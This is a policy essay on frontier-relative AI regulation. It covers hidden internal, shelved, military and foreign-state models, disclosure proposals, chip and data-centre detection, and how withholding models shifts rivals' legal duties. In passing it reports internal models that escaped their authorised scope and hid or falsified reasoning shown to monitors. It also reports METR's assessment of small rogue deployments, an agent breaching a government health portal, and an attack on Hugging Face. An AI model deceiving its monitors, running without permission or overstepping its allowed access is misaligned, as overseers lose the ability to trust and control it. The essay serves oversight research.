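A proof shows that a model has an ability but doesn't give the model a score on any index. Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had worked together for months, so some of the achievement may come from patient use by an expert. The OpenAI evidence is stronger on this point. The company kept posing open problems in roughly the same way as its models changed, and the breakthroughs came only with the 0.76 model in its *Perplexity and Intelligence*, so the model probably made the difference. OpenAI does not name the 0.76 model, but Mowshowitz reads the company's chart as showing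 a further gap between GPT-6.2, which customers can use, and the next internal model.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had abandoned a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Its ability scores, which a frontier-relative rule would need, were not published with the news.

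| Hidden model | Earliest dated sign | Later event | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR tested an early version in March | Anthropic announced it in April and documented Fable 5, a safeguarded successor, on 9 June | About 1 month to publication and 3 to a broadly comparable release |
| Claude research version | Anthropic announced a result on 10 August | Alpöge announced his proof on 20 November, reportedly also with an unreleased version | Over 3 months, if the model is the same |
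| OpenAI's mathematics model | OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September | Axios still described the model as unreleased on 24 November | About 2 to 3 months so far |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Press reports on 28 September | GPT-6.2 Astra was available by late November | Up to 2 months, plus the time before the reports |

The GPT-6.1 estimate assumes that GPT-6.2 is at least as capable, which is likely, but OpenAI has not shown it. The Mythos estimate ignores other companies' releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had closed the gap sooner on individual hacking tasks, where it overtook Mythos.

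A gap of two or three months is therefore a reasonable estimate for 2026. At the recent rate of about 1.3 points a month on Epoch's index, three months is about four points. With d at 10 and a public frontier of 163, the line is at 153. If a hidden model scores 167, the line should be at 157. A rule based on the public frontier would then also cover models between 153 and 157, a small error on the cautious side. The more serious error is that it would miss the 167-point model, because the regulator doesn't know it should be regulating it.

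The estimate is probably low. The table omits any model that nobody has mentioned, and each case in it came to light because a company, an employee or a journalist chose to reveal something, usually some time after the model had acquired the ability.

### What unnamed employees and outside testers add

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, describes a wider gap. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies hold unreleased models "far more powerful" than any they have released, and that researchers have struggled to control these models in internal tests. Some of the most advanced ones reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees doubt that the companies can release the models safely.

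The companies' replies don't address the size of the gap. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. The existence of stronger internal models is well supported by OpenAI's own chart and both companies' mathematical announcements. The claim that they are "far more powerful" is harder to evaluate because it comes with no score or date, the sources are anonymous, and alarmed people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Mills does report disagreement among the sources, some of whom think the control problems are fixable while others want the companies to stop training new models.

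Her sources also describe a debate about keeping future frontier models inside the companies permanently. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a version in which customers would get some of a model's abilities through products for business, science and mathematics. If the public frontier did not advance for a year while internal models kept improving at the recent rate, the gap would reach about 16 points, nearly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The two-to-three-month estimate holds only while companies keep releasing what they build.

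For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same period. Each company also gave METR access to its models' raw reasoning. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make one hard to shut down.

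This is close to the access a regulator would need to find F. But METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capability or safety, because its work depends on good relations with them. Any of the four could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, and each could redact or anonymise what it had shared. None could veto the final report, and METR regards this as an improvement on earlier arrangements. So METR may have had a good idea of which company was ahead that spring, but it had agreed to a process in which it wouldn't tell anyone. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

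### Which hidden models count, and from when

"Unreleased" covers several situations. In principle all of them count, but the date and the score to use differ.

| Kind of model | Example | Score to use | Date from which it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in training | Any large run now under way | The latest saved version that someone has tested | The date of that test |
| In use inside the company | OpenAI's mathematics model | A full test with the tools that staff use | First test or first use in real work, whichever is earlier |
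| Restricted release | Claude Mythos Preview | The version that selected users get, or a stronger internal one | The internal date, not the announcement |
| Shelved | GPT-6.1 Astra | The tests made before the company shelved it | The date of those tests |
| Released with safeguards | Claude Fable 5.2 | The underlying model without safeguards | The first test without safeguards |

A model still in training is the hardest kind to assign a date to. Its developer can test saved versions, but the later stages of training can add a great deal, so an early score may be far too low. If only tested versions count, the true frontier will sometimes be higher than anyone has measured. A forecast of the finished model could be counted instead, but it isn't a level that any model has reached. A forecast is still good enough for imposing precautions on the developer. Unreleased models were responsible for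 the attack on Hugging Face, so precautions that wait for a finished product would come too late.

The end of training is a poor date to assign to a model in internal use, because staff may already rely on the model before then. Anthropic's staff, for example, relied on Mythos Preview before its development had finished. Anthropic also tested the model's alignment for 24 hours before opening it to wide internal use, and the date of that test could be used instead. A regulator could ask every company for the date of such a test.

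Shelving a model doesn't lower the frontier of AI capability, because the company usually still has the weights and can use them. Even if it deleted them, it could probably train a similar model again. A rule meant to address only present danger might reasonably exclude a deleted model, but it should require proof of deletion.

Safeguards are another problem, because the same weights can score differently with and without them, as with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Kwon and Casper add that companies may give these versions tools that customers never get, such as the ability to start training runs. When the versions differ in capability, the internal version is the one that has reached the frontier.

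When a hidden model is C, the rule puts duties on its own developer, and counting the model early does little harm. When it is F, it can end other developers' duties, so a regulator should have a verified score before counting it. If Alder's competitor has an untested training run that might reach 163, the regulator has good reason to watch the competitor but should not stop watching Alder on that basis.

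### Whether the law reaches them

Kwon and Casper found three gaps through which internal models could escape the frontier AI rules that existed or were under discussion in January 2026. The gaps were unclear scope, compliance checks made at fixed moments, and regulators' lack of information.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that companies use only internally, because the Act mostly ties a provider's duties to placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper describe how the duties could still apply. Under Article 3(11), a company can put an AI system into service by supplying it for its own use. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that it puts into service. A company that connects a new model to its code and computing clusters has arguably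 done this. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but a system used to speed up work on the next commercial model shouldn't qualify.

This route is plausible but uncertain. Recital 97 also contains an exemption for models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service, although under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always carry their obligations. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding by themselves, and Kwon and Casper call the key boundaries untested. The route also requires the company to use the system in the EU, so a developer might avoid coverage by keeping the model out of its European offices. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, can't fill these gaps because it applies only to models that the Act already covers.

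California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use more directly. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, but they also require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must review their safeguards before they deploy a model or use it "extensively internally", and must send regulators a confidential summary of internal risks every quarter. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. A company could therefore argue that a few hundred researchers running Alder's successor every day are still experimenting. Both laws require public reports only when a developer deploys a model externally. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed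 or operating at least partly in the state.

An assessment of an internal model can quickly go out of date. Internal models can change daily, since no customer needs a stable version. Developers fine-tune them, add tools and split them into variants. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and modifies throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change looked important.

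The Code of Practice handles this best on paper. It calls for evaluation throughout a model's life, whenever its training compute, the compute used to run it, or its tools and access pass set thresholds, and for an updated report when capabilities change materially. But the provider decides whether a change is material. In California and New York, companies write their own criteria for when a modification requires disclosure, with the quarterly summary as a backstop. Epoch's index has recently risen about four points a quarter, so a summary could be out of date by as much as the estimated gap between the public and true frontiers.

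When a company sells a model, users, researchers and rivals all learn something about it, but they can't learn about an internal model this way. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need to know about a model's compute and capabilities to establish that a law applies, but can demand that information only after establishing that it does. Their clearest example is a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let officials request code, training data and weights from covered developers, but officials would have to know which developers to ask. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment wouldn't cover internal models, because the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody.

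New York partly solves this circularity by requiring large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew their registration every two years. California has no register. The circularity is probably less serious for the companies most likely to have the most capable model, since regulators already know that OpenAI and Anthropic exist, than for a well-funded newcomer that sells nothing. Regulators still need to learn which models the known companies have and how good those models are, and a register of developers doesn't list models.

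Regulators receive limited information. The American summaries cover risk but omit the underlying test data, and there is no mechanism for checking them independently. The European Code requires detailed reports on capabilities when a provider places a model on the market, but for a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety processes and reports of serious incidents. None of these documents has to contain a score that a regulator could use as F. California may pass the reports it receives to the federal government, so a federal agency could in principle collect them, but it would receive only summaries.

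### Whistleblowers as a source

Employees can fill some of these gaps. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation. It also protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That protection may not cover an engineer who knows that a new model beat every public one but whose job doesn't involve safety. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent provision in New York's law. Even protected employees have to recognise that what they know is legally significant and accept the risk to their careers.

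Mills's report illustrates what such sources can provide. Two dozen people established that something important was happening inside two companies, which no statute had brought to light, but they didn't supply a measurement. A regulator such as the European Commission could use a report like this to decide whom to question and which documents to demand. It would be a poor basis for changing anyone's duties, because an anonymous remark that nobody can check might then release a rival from a duty.

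### Whether a secret result is "recorded"

The AI Act's bar depends on the capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models. In ordinary English, a company records a result when it writes the result down, even if it never publishes it. This reading fits the purpose of the law, since an unreleased model can be just as dangerous, and it fits the Code's expectation that providers test models throughout their lifecycle. The Commission could obtain the records through its power to demand documents.

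There are two objections to this reading. First, a provider has to judge whether its own model meets the definition, and it can't compare that model with results it has never seen. Second, the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. An unreleased model that a company uses to develop its next one seems to fit this exclusion, in which case its capabilities wouldn't be in the reference set even if the company had recorded them.

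Recital 97 complicates the second objection. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the exclusion ends at that point and the recorded results count. This untested recital therefore determines both whether a hidden model is subject to duties and whether it can raise the threshold for other models. The better reading is probably that unpublished results count once a company has put the model to real internal use, but not while the model is still in development.

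This may change little in practice. Suppose Alder's competitor has recorded a score of 163 and told only the Commission. Alder's developer can't cite that score to argue that Alder is no longer among the most advanced models. The Commission could take the score into account on its own initiative, but it would then have to explain its decision without showing the main evidence.

### What developers could disclose

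In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a way to make these models more visible. They focus on models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining its core infrastructure. A model counts even if customers can also use it, because its internal role creates the risk. Developers would report on capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changed significantly. They would publish a high-level version and give the details to regulators or trusted assessors.

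Because companies would bear some costs, Charnock and colleagues pick out four priority questions:

1. What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and how will it respond?
2. How do the internal models' capabilities differ, broadly, from those of public models?
3. What safety measures apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

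Only the question about capabilities bears on the frontier. A company could answer it truthfully by reporting a step change in hacking, and everyone would then know that the true frontier had moved, but not where it was. The longer list also includes scores on public benchmarks such as RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. Those scores would be more useful for calculating F, though Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest models may be close to the maximum on both.

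The main objection to disclosing details of internal models is trade secrecy. Saying which family a model belongs to could reveal a new pretraining run long before the resulting model is released, and figures on computing power could expose a company's research strategy. News of a sudden shift of computing power to internal research might also prompt rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can publish after a short delay, give sensitive figures in relative terms, and share the rest with assessors under confidentiality agreements.

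OpenAI's perplexity figures are some evidence that companies can tolerate the competitive harm of disclosure, at least for scores. OpenAI admitted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but published them because it considered shared safety measures more urgent. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that this was more than Anthropic had shared. Nathan Calvin suspects that the unredacted version of METR's November report contains equivalent figures for Anthropic's models, though he has no inside information. Anthropic did publish benchmark results for Mythos Preview before releasing it. But both companies chose what to publish and when, and a company that expected to look bad might have chosen differently.

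The security objection to disclosure is that describing safeguards can help people, or the model being supervised, defeat them. Charnock and colleagues say companies can usually describe the training methods that shape a model's behaviour without exposing a weakness, but should share details of monitoring systems only with trusted reviewers through secure channels. The objection is weak against publishing capability scores, because they don't reveal how the monitoring works. Publishing them could still make the model a more attractive target for theft.

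Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports. They think developers have weak incentives to mislead, because a published statement leaves a record that regulators can use if it proves false. This is plausible for a general safety report, but less convincing if the report also decides whether a developer or its competitor has legal duties, because developers would then have much more to gain by misleading.

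## Military, intelligence and foreign state systems

Every proposal for revealing companies' hidden models relies on an official who can at least question the developer. Armies and intelligence agencies mostly don't have to answer such questions. Legislators usually exempt military and intelligence systems from AI laws, staff who discuss those systems can go to prison, and no regulator has authority over another country's government. Anyone who wants a rule to follow the true frontier still has to decide how to treat these models.

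### What AI laws leave out

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on a system's purpose, regardless of who runs it, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, and Recital 24 explains that a system built for an army comes under the Act once someone uses it for civilian work, even temporarily.

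The exemption covers AI systems, but the Act's extra duties for the most advanced models apply to general-purpose models, so a company that sells one model to both the public and a defence ministry should still have those duties. A model that a ministry trained for itself would probably never reach the market, so the duties wouldn't apply, and the Commission would have no clear way to demand the model's test results when working out F.

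The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a human-rights treaty with no capability threshold. Under Article 3(2), governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty.

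In the United States, Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so the military needs no exemption from one. The White House's 2025 instructions to agencies on their use of AI don't apply to national security systems. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a separate framework that told defence and intelligence agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI every year. Such a list could show that an agency uses AI to pick targets, but not how capable the model is.

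State laws cover even less, because the US Constitution prevents states from regulating the federal government's own operations. California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and lets companies redact their published documents to protect national security. A developer could comply fully without disclosing anything about the version of its model that an intelligence agency uses. Congress's intelligence committees can ask about classified programmes, but they couldn't share a score with California or a rival developer.

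### Commercial models in classified use

Most of what the public knows about state use of advanced AI concerns commercial models. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. It said that agencies were already using the models in classified settings and that the models refused less often when given classified material. The next month the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

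Commercial models adapted for military and intelligence agencies are probably close in capability to their developer's best models. The company does the expensive training, and the adaptation mostly changes which requests the model will carry out, which languages and documents it handles well, and which tools it can use. Security approval for classified networks may leave the agency's version somewhat behind the public one. If a company gives an agency early access to an unreleased model, the agency could be about as far ahead of the public as the company is.

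In a narrow field the agency could get much more out of the same weights. Professional hackers with secret tools and data are good at elicitation, and their results may stay classified. IFP suggests that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation data on how much AI helps its codebreaking. Civilian evaluators would otherwise never see such evidence.

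### Evidence for separate state projects

A state could also train its own model from scratch. The public record on the United States contains proposals to do this but little else. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. This suggests that the commission, which advises Congress, knew of no such programme, but one could have existed without its knowledge.

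Cost is a weak argument against such a project. A hundred thousand chips would fill about 12,500 standard eight-chip servers, and according to IFP an advanced server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The total would be billions of dollars, far more than the announced contracts, but American intelligence budgets are large enough to hide it. A better argument is that a state would have to take a noticeable share of the chips, specialised buildings and experienced researchers, which are mostly at a few companies.

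There is more evidence about China's military because its units publish many of their tenders. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of these documents from three years. It finds that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys models that others trained on American chips or distilled from American models, and also buys advanced American chips.

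The quantities are small by frontier standards. The largest contract in WireScreen's *Red line* is for a 474-node cluster, which the PLA's National University of Defense Technology bought for about $55 million. Assuming eight chips per node, the cluster has about 3,800 chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 56 restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities and research institutions over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. C4ADS says its findings understate the true volume, and WireScreen sells this kind of data and was publicising its product. Even so, nothing in these records looks like a military project to train a model beyond what Chinese companies sell.

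A secret project wouldn't publish its tenders, so the case against a hidden Chinese lead rests more on resources. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and that Chinese models trail by about eight months. A state project would have to overcome that deficit with a fraction of the country's compute. At 1.3 points a month on Epoch's index, eight months is about ten points, so a Chinese model could be well ahead of those from China's own companies and still trail the American public frontier.

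One would expect no public evidence if no such project existed, or if one existed and had good security. The lack of evidence is therefore no reason to believe in a secret lead.

### Counting chips

Anyone looking for an undeclared project would probably start with chips, because so few companies make them. The table shows roughly how many a project needs. The times assume H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chips of 2023, with the same peak speed and 35% average utilization as in the earlier calculation of training compute. The power figures and verdicts on detection come from *How to Catch a GPU*, with power scaled in proportion to the number of chips.

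| H100s or equivalent | Power | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 45 years | 226 years | Fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 4.5 years | 23 years | Cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 5 months | 2.3 years | Satellites mostly find it unless someone hides it |
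| 100,000 | 100 MW | 17 days | 12 weeks | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |

So an undeclared run that matched the largest known one in a reasonable time would need something like the bottom row.

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which is its rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, because in just over a week a million chips could do as much computation as Grok 4's training run. Most of the missing chips are probably scattered among small owners, but an inventory can't show this.

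Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. The high and low estimates differ by the equivalent of 13 clusters of the size in the table's bottom row.

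The AI Futures Project has estimated how much compute China could secretly divert before a deal with the United States to slow AI. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, if China began a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The estimate assumes that both governments act competently, and it doesn't account for detection after the diversion. A commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world stock above 100 million, so the estimate is for a future with several times today's supply. The project's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

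A state can also use chips it doesn't own. WireScreen describes a contract in which a logistics branch of the PLA rents chip time from Paratera, a commercial provider, so the military submits its jobs to an ordinary data centre. IFP reports a White House claim that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, was trained on Nvidia chips in Thailand through a cloud service. In both cases, an inventory of chips and their owners would be correct but wouldn't show who was using them.

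### Finding the building

A data centre gives off heat, and its cooling equipment is visible from above. A 10,000-chip site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but has cooling towers or large chillers normally found at much bigger buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a test in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed four smaller ones. This single open study is the main evidence for the 10,000-chip limit, and intelligence agencies may do better.

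Recognising a data centre is also easier than finding one, because the success of a search across a whole country depends on how many ordinary buildings the classifier would flag by mistake. Epoch AI usually starts with news, permits and company documents, then uses satellite images to confirm what they suggest. The facilities in its catalogue hold only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, though it aimed to cover only large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch as saying that some data centres are too obscure to appear in such sources, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. A secret state project would try to escape notice in the same ways.

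If the utility cooperates, electricity records can help identify AI sites. These sites draw a high, flat load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, while 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. A hostile government could also build its own power plant or keep its utility's records secret.

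Detection becomes much faster once inspectors can put a meter on a site. Training repeats the same step thousands of times, so the power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a meter outside the chips can detect this rhythm when an operator hides training inside ordinary use of a model. The method caught most disguised runs within a day. With the best disguise, about one run in seven went undetected after a day, but training an equally good model took 93% more compute. These results apply only to sites that operators have declared and allowed others to meter. For undeclared sites, *How to Catch a GPU* estimates the size at which detection fails but not how long detection would take. Satellites should photograph a 100-megawatt site many times during construction, before any training starts, if analysts know where to look.

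### Staff, informers and intelligence agencies

In some ways, the people working on a covert AI project are harder to hide than its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or to advanced chip design and manufacture, few enough for a government to notice when many of them change jobs or drop out of public view. According to the report, a covert project would probably also leave a substantial money trail through purchases of chips and data-centre parts.

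*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies begin with a list of people and organisations likely to do restricted work. The agencies could then interview researchers and those close to them, search financial records for hiring and chip rentals, and run sting operations that offer researchers a place on a fake secret project. But a researcher who takes a security clearance may only be helping an agency install a commercial model. And if AI does more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people.

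A data centre also needs technicians, electricians and suppliers, any of whom could report it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that relies on such reports. It argues that whistleblowers would come forward because governments would sign the treaty only if concern about AI was already widespread, and it recommends that leaders describe reporting as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. Without a treaty, that reasoning doesn't apply. Someone who exposed a lawful classified programme would be committing a crime, and could be punished far more harshly in an authoritarian state.

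IFP wants American intelligence agencies to track large stocks of compute abroad, much as they track nuclear material in support of international inspectors. It proposes a joint unit that would collect information from Chinese laboratory executives, regulators, computer systems and chip companies. The proposal suggests that IFP considers current collection inadequate, but outsiders can't tell what the agencies already know.

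### From a detected project to a capability score

If analysts found a site with 100,000 chips and learned that it had trained one model for twelve weeks, they could estimate the training compute at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but they wouldn't know how good the developers' methods were. At the fastest rate of algorithmic progress that Epoch cites, 5.3 times a year, a team a year behind the leading companies would get about the same result as a leading company with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a team a year ahead would match one with 2.6 × 10²⁷. That is a 28-fold range, even for a well-observed run. The analysts would also have to establish that the site was training a language model and not, say, simulating weapons or serving customers.

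A state can reach the frontier without a large training run by stealing the best model's weights, which leaves no chips or cooling towers for others to find. IFP says AI companies can't currently stop well-resourced state hackers from doing this. Distillation also narrows the gap, but more slowly. IFP cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the American lead over China.

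Only a spy could obtain a score for one of these systems, for example by copying an internal test report. The regulator would still need to know which harness and effort setting the testers used, and whether they wrote the report for superiors who wanted good news. The intelligence agency that obtained the report would probably refuse to let a civilian regulator act on it.

### The bomber gap

American intelligence made a well-known error of this kind in the 1950s. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, the Soviet Union displayed its new long-range bomber, which NATO called the Bison. According to the usual account, ten flew past, turned round out of sight and came back with eight more, so observers counted 28. The show proved that the Soviet Union had built a modern bomber and could fly 18 at once.

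American analysts inferred that the Soviet Union was already producing heavy bombers quickly. Estimates of its fleet for 1960 went as high as 800, and Congress voted the Air Force more money than President Eisenhower had requested. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers, favoured the high estimates.

In July 1956 the United States began sending U-2 spy planes over Soviet territory. Their photographs of nine long-range bomber bases in the western Soviet Union showed no Bison bombers, although the Air Force believed nearly 100 were in service. The estimates fell over the following years, and in 1960 the Soviet fleet actually had fewer than 200 heavy bombers.

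A striking result from a foreign laboratory today is like the fly-past. It shows that somebody has a capable model, but an observer who concludes that the whole state programme is ahead is making assumptions about what they haven't seen, just as the fly-past didn't show the factory or the other bases. That mistake would be harder to correct with AI, because photographs can establish how many bombers there are, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show how well its models perform.

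An error like this would also loosen a frontier-relative rule. Suppose the line is 10 points below the frontier, and intelligence officials report a foreign military model at 175. The line moves to 165, and duties end for both Alder, at 150, and its competitor, at 163. If the foreign model really scores 155, the regulator has exempted the two most capable companies in the example because of a mistaken report.

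### Three ways to treat state systems in a rule

Legislators could exclude state systems entirely, as current laws more or less do, so that governments have no duties and nobody counts their models. Governments accept this because it doesn't require them to share secrets, but it leaves what could be the most dangerous models without an outside check.

Confidential declarations could allow state systems to be counted. This is feasible within one country, where officials with security clearances could test an agency's models and compare them with commercial ones. It is much harder between rival countries. An article in War on the Rocks, an outlet that covers defence policy, considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. It argues that any additional assurance may expose valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves doubts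 that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. Better AI tools don't solve this, because the tools that help inspectors detect violations also help them infer other secrets from the same data.

IFP hopes that technology can loosen this constraint. A trusted AI inspector could examine a country's systems, report only whether the country had kept the agreement, and then erase its own memory. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. The inspector's yes-or-no answer also wouldn't provide a capability score. If a government declared a score itself, it would have reason to overstate it to impress a rival, as with the Bisons, or understate it to avoid alarming one. Even if a score were honest, others could infer something about it when the rule released a company from its duties.

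The remaining option is to bind states to a limit that is set without measuring their models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. A secret state model would violate the treaty but couldn't change the limit. However, such a low limit makes violations hard to find, because a hundred H100s could reach it in about five and a half months and would fit in a shipping container. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore considers the search for hidden sites the part of any such agreement most likely to fail.

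If the aim is only to decide which companies owe duties, leaving state systems out of F seems best, because missing a hidden leading model does less harm than counting an unverified one. Governments would need separate rules for their own models.

### The US-China dialogue

The only current talks between the two leading AI powers that might address this began in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The other main element is a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). "Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue's name is less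 specific than it sounds.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the dialogue to advance when the two leaders met in Shenzhen the following week, and the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. The sides had already agreed on the alert channel. None of these announcements commits either government to declare its military models, its large training runs or any model's scores. Shared testing methods would be a useful start, since two countries can't compare scores from different tests.

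The alert channel itself needs more work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals.

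An alert like that could reveal a model unknown to outsiders, as the attack on Hugging Face did, though it would give little information about how the model ranked. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to think it can catch up. IFP would use the dialogue to discuss which verification technologies each side might accept, and whether the two countries or a third party should do the auditing.

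## How withholding or releasing a model changes rivals' duties

Even if a rule excludes state systems from F, commercial developers can still move F. The company with the best model decides when others learn about it, and under a frontier-relative rule this decision can change what its competitors must do.

Suppose a leading developer, L, sells a model that scores 160 and has an unreleased one that scores 170. Three rivals, A, B and C, have models that score 152, 146 and 140. (A and C are companies here, not the symbols in the earlier formulas.) L finished training the 170 model on 1 January, and nobody outside L knows about it. L can keep hiding it, publish its score without selling it, or sell access to it from 1 July.

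| Rule | L hides the model | L publishes only the score | L sells access from 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties within 10 points of the best known model | L and A have duties | Only L has duties | Only L has duties |
| Restrictions above the level already on sale | Start above 160 | Start above 160 | Start above 170 |
| Competitor clause that binds only a developer 10 points ahead | L appears 8 points ahead, so outsiders think it is free | L is visibly 18 points ahead and bound | L is visibly 18 points ahead and bound |
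| Nine-month lag from the end of training | Only L can use the model for AI research, from 1 October | Only L, from 1 October | L and its customers, from 1 October |
| Nine-month lag from release | Nobody can use it for AI research | Nobody | L and its customers, from the following 1 April |

### Duties near the frontier

While L hides its best model, the line is at 150 and the rule covers L and A. Once L reveals that the model scores 170, the line rises to 160 and A's duties end. This happens even if L doesn't sell the model, because the rule counts all known models. L has duties for its existing model either way, but hiding the new one also lets L avoid duties for it, unless the rule covers internal deployment.

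L could also release a weakened version that scores 162, which would give it a slightly better product to sell and leave A's duties in place. A remains covered as long as the best known score is 162 or lower, so a version that scores 163 would free A. L can't bring C into scope by hiding models. Even if L had never revealed one, A's 152 would be the best known score and the line would be at 142, so the rule would cover A and B but not C.

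L has less incentive to withhold a model when distance from the frontier is measured in time. Under a twelve-month definition of frontier AI, a model that L releases in July doesn't raise the threshold until the following July. By withholding it, L would give up sales now to burden rivals a year later, when their models would have changed anyway. The European AI Act also weakens the incentive, because even after L's release, A would still have to persuade the Commission that it had fallen behind.

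### Restrictions above the available level

Now suppose A has a new model at 166 ready for sale, and the law requires special approval for anything better than what customers can already buy. While L keeps its best model hidden, the best model on sale is at 160, so A needs approval. If L gets approval for its 170 model and sells it, A can launch the next day without approval, and B and C can also release models up to 170.

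L therefore pays for the approval and its rivals benefit. Each company would prefer someone else to go first, which slows releases, but each release lets everyone else go further. If the rule allowed small steps, say 5 points above the available level, L wouldn't need approval. It could sell a version at 165 and then the full model at 170, and any rival could then sell a model at 175.

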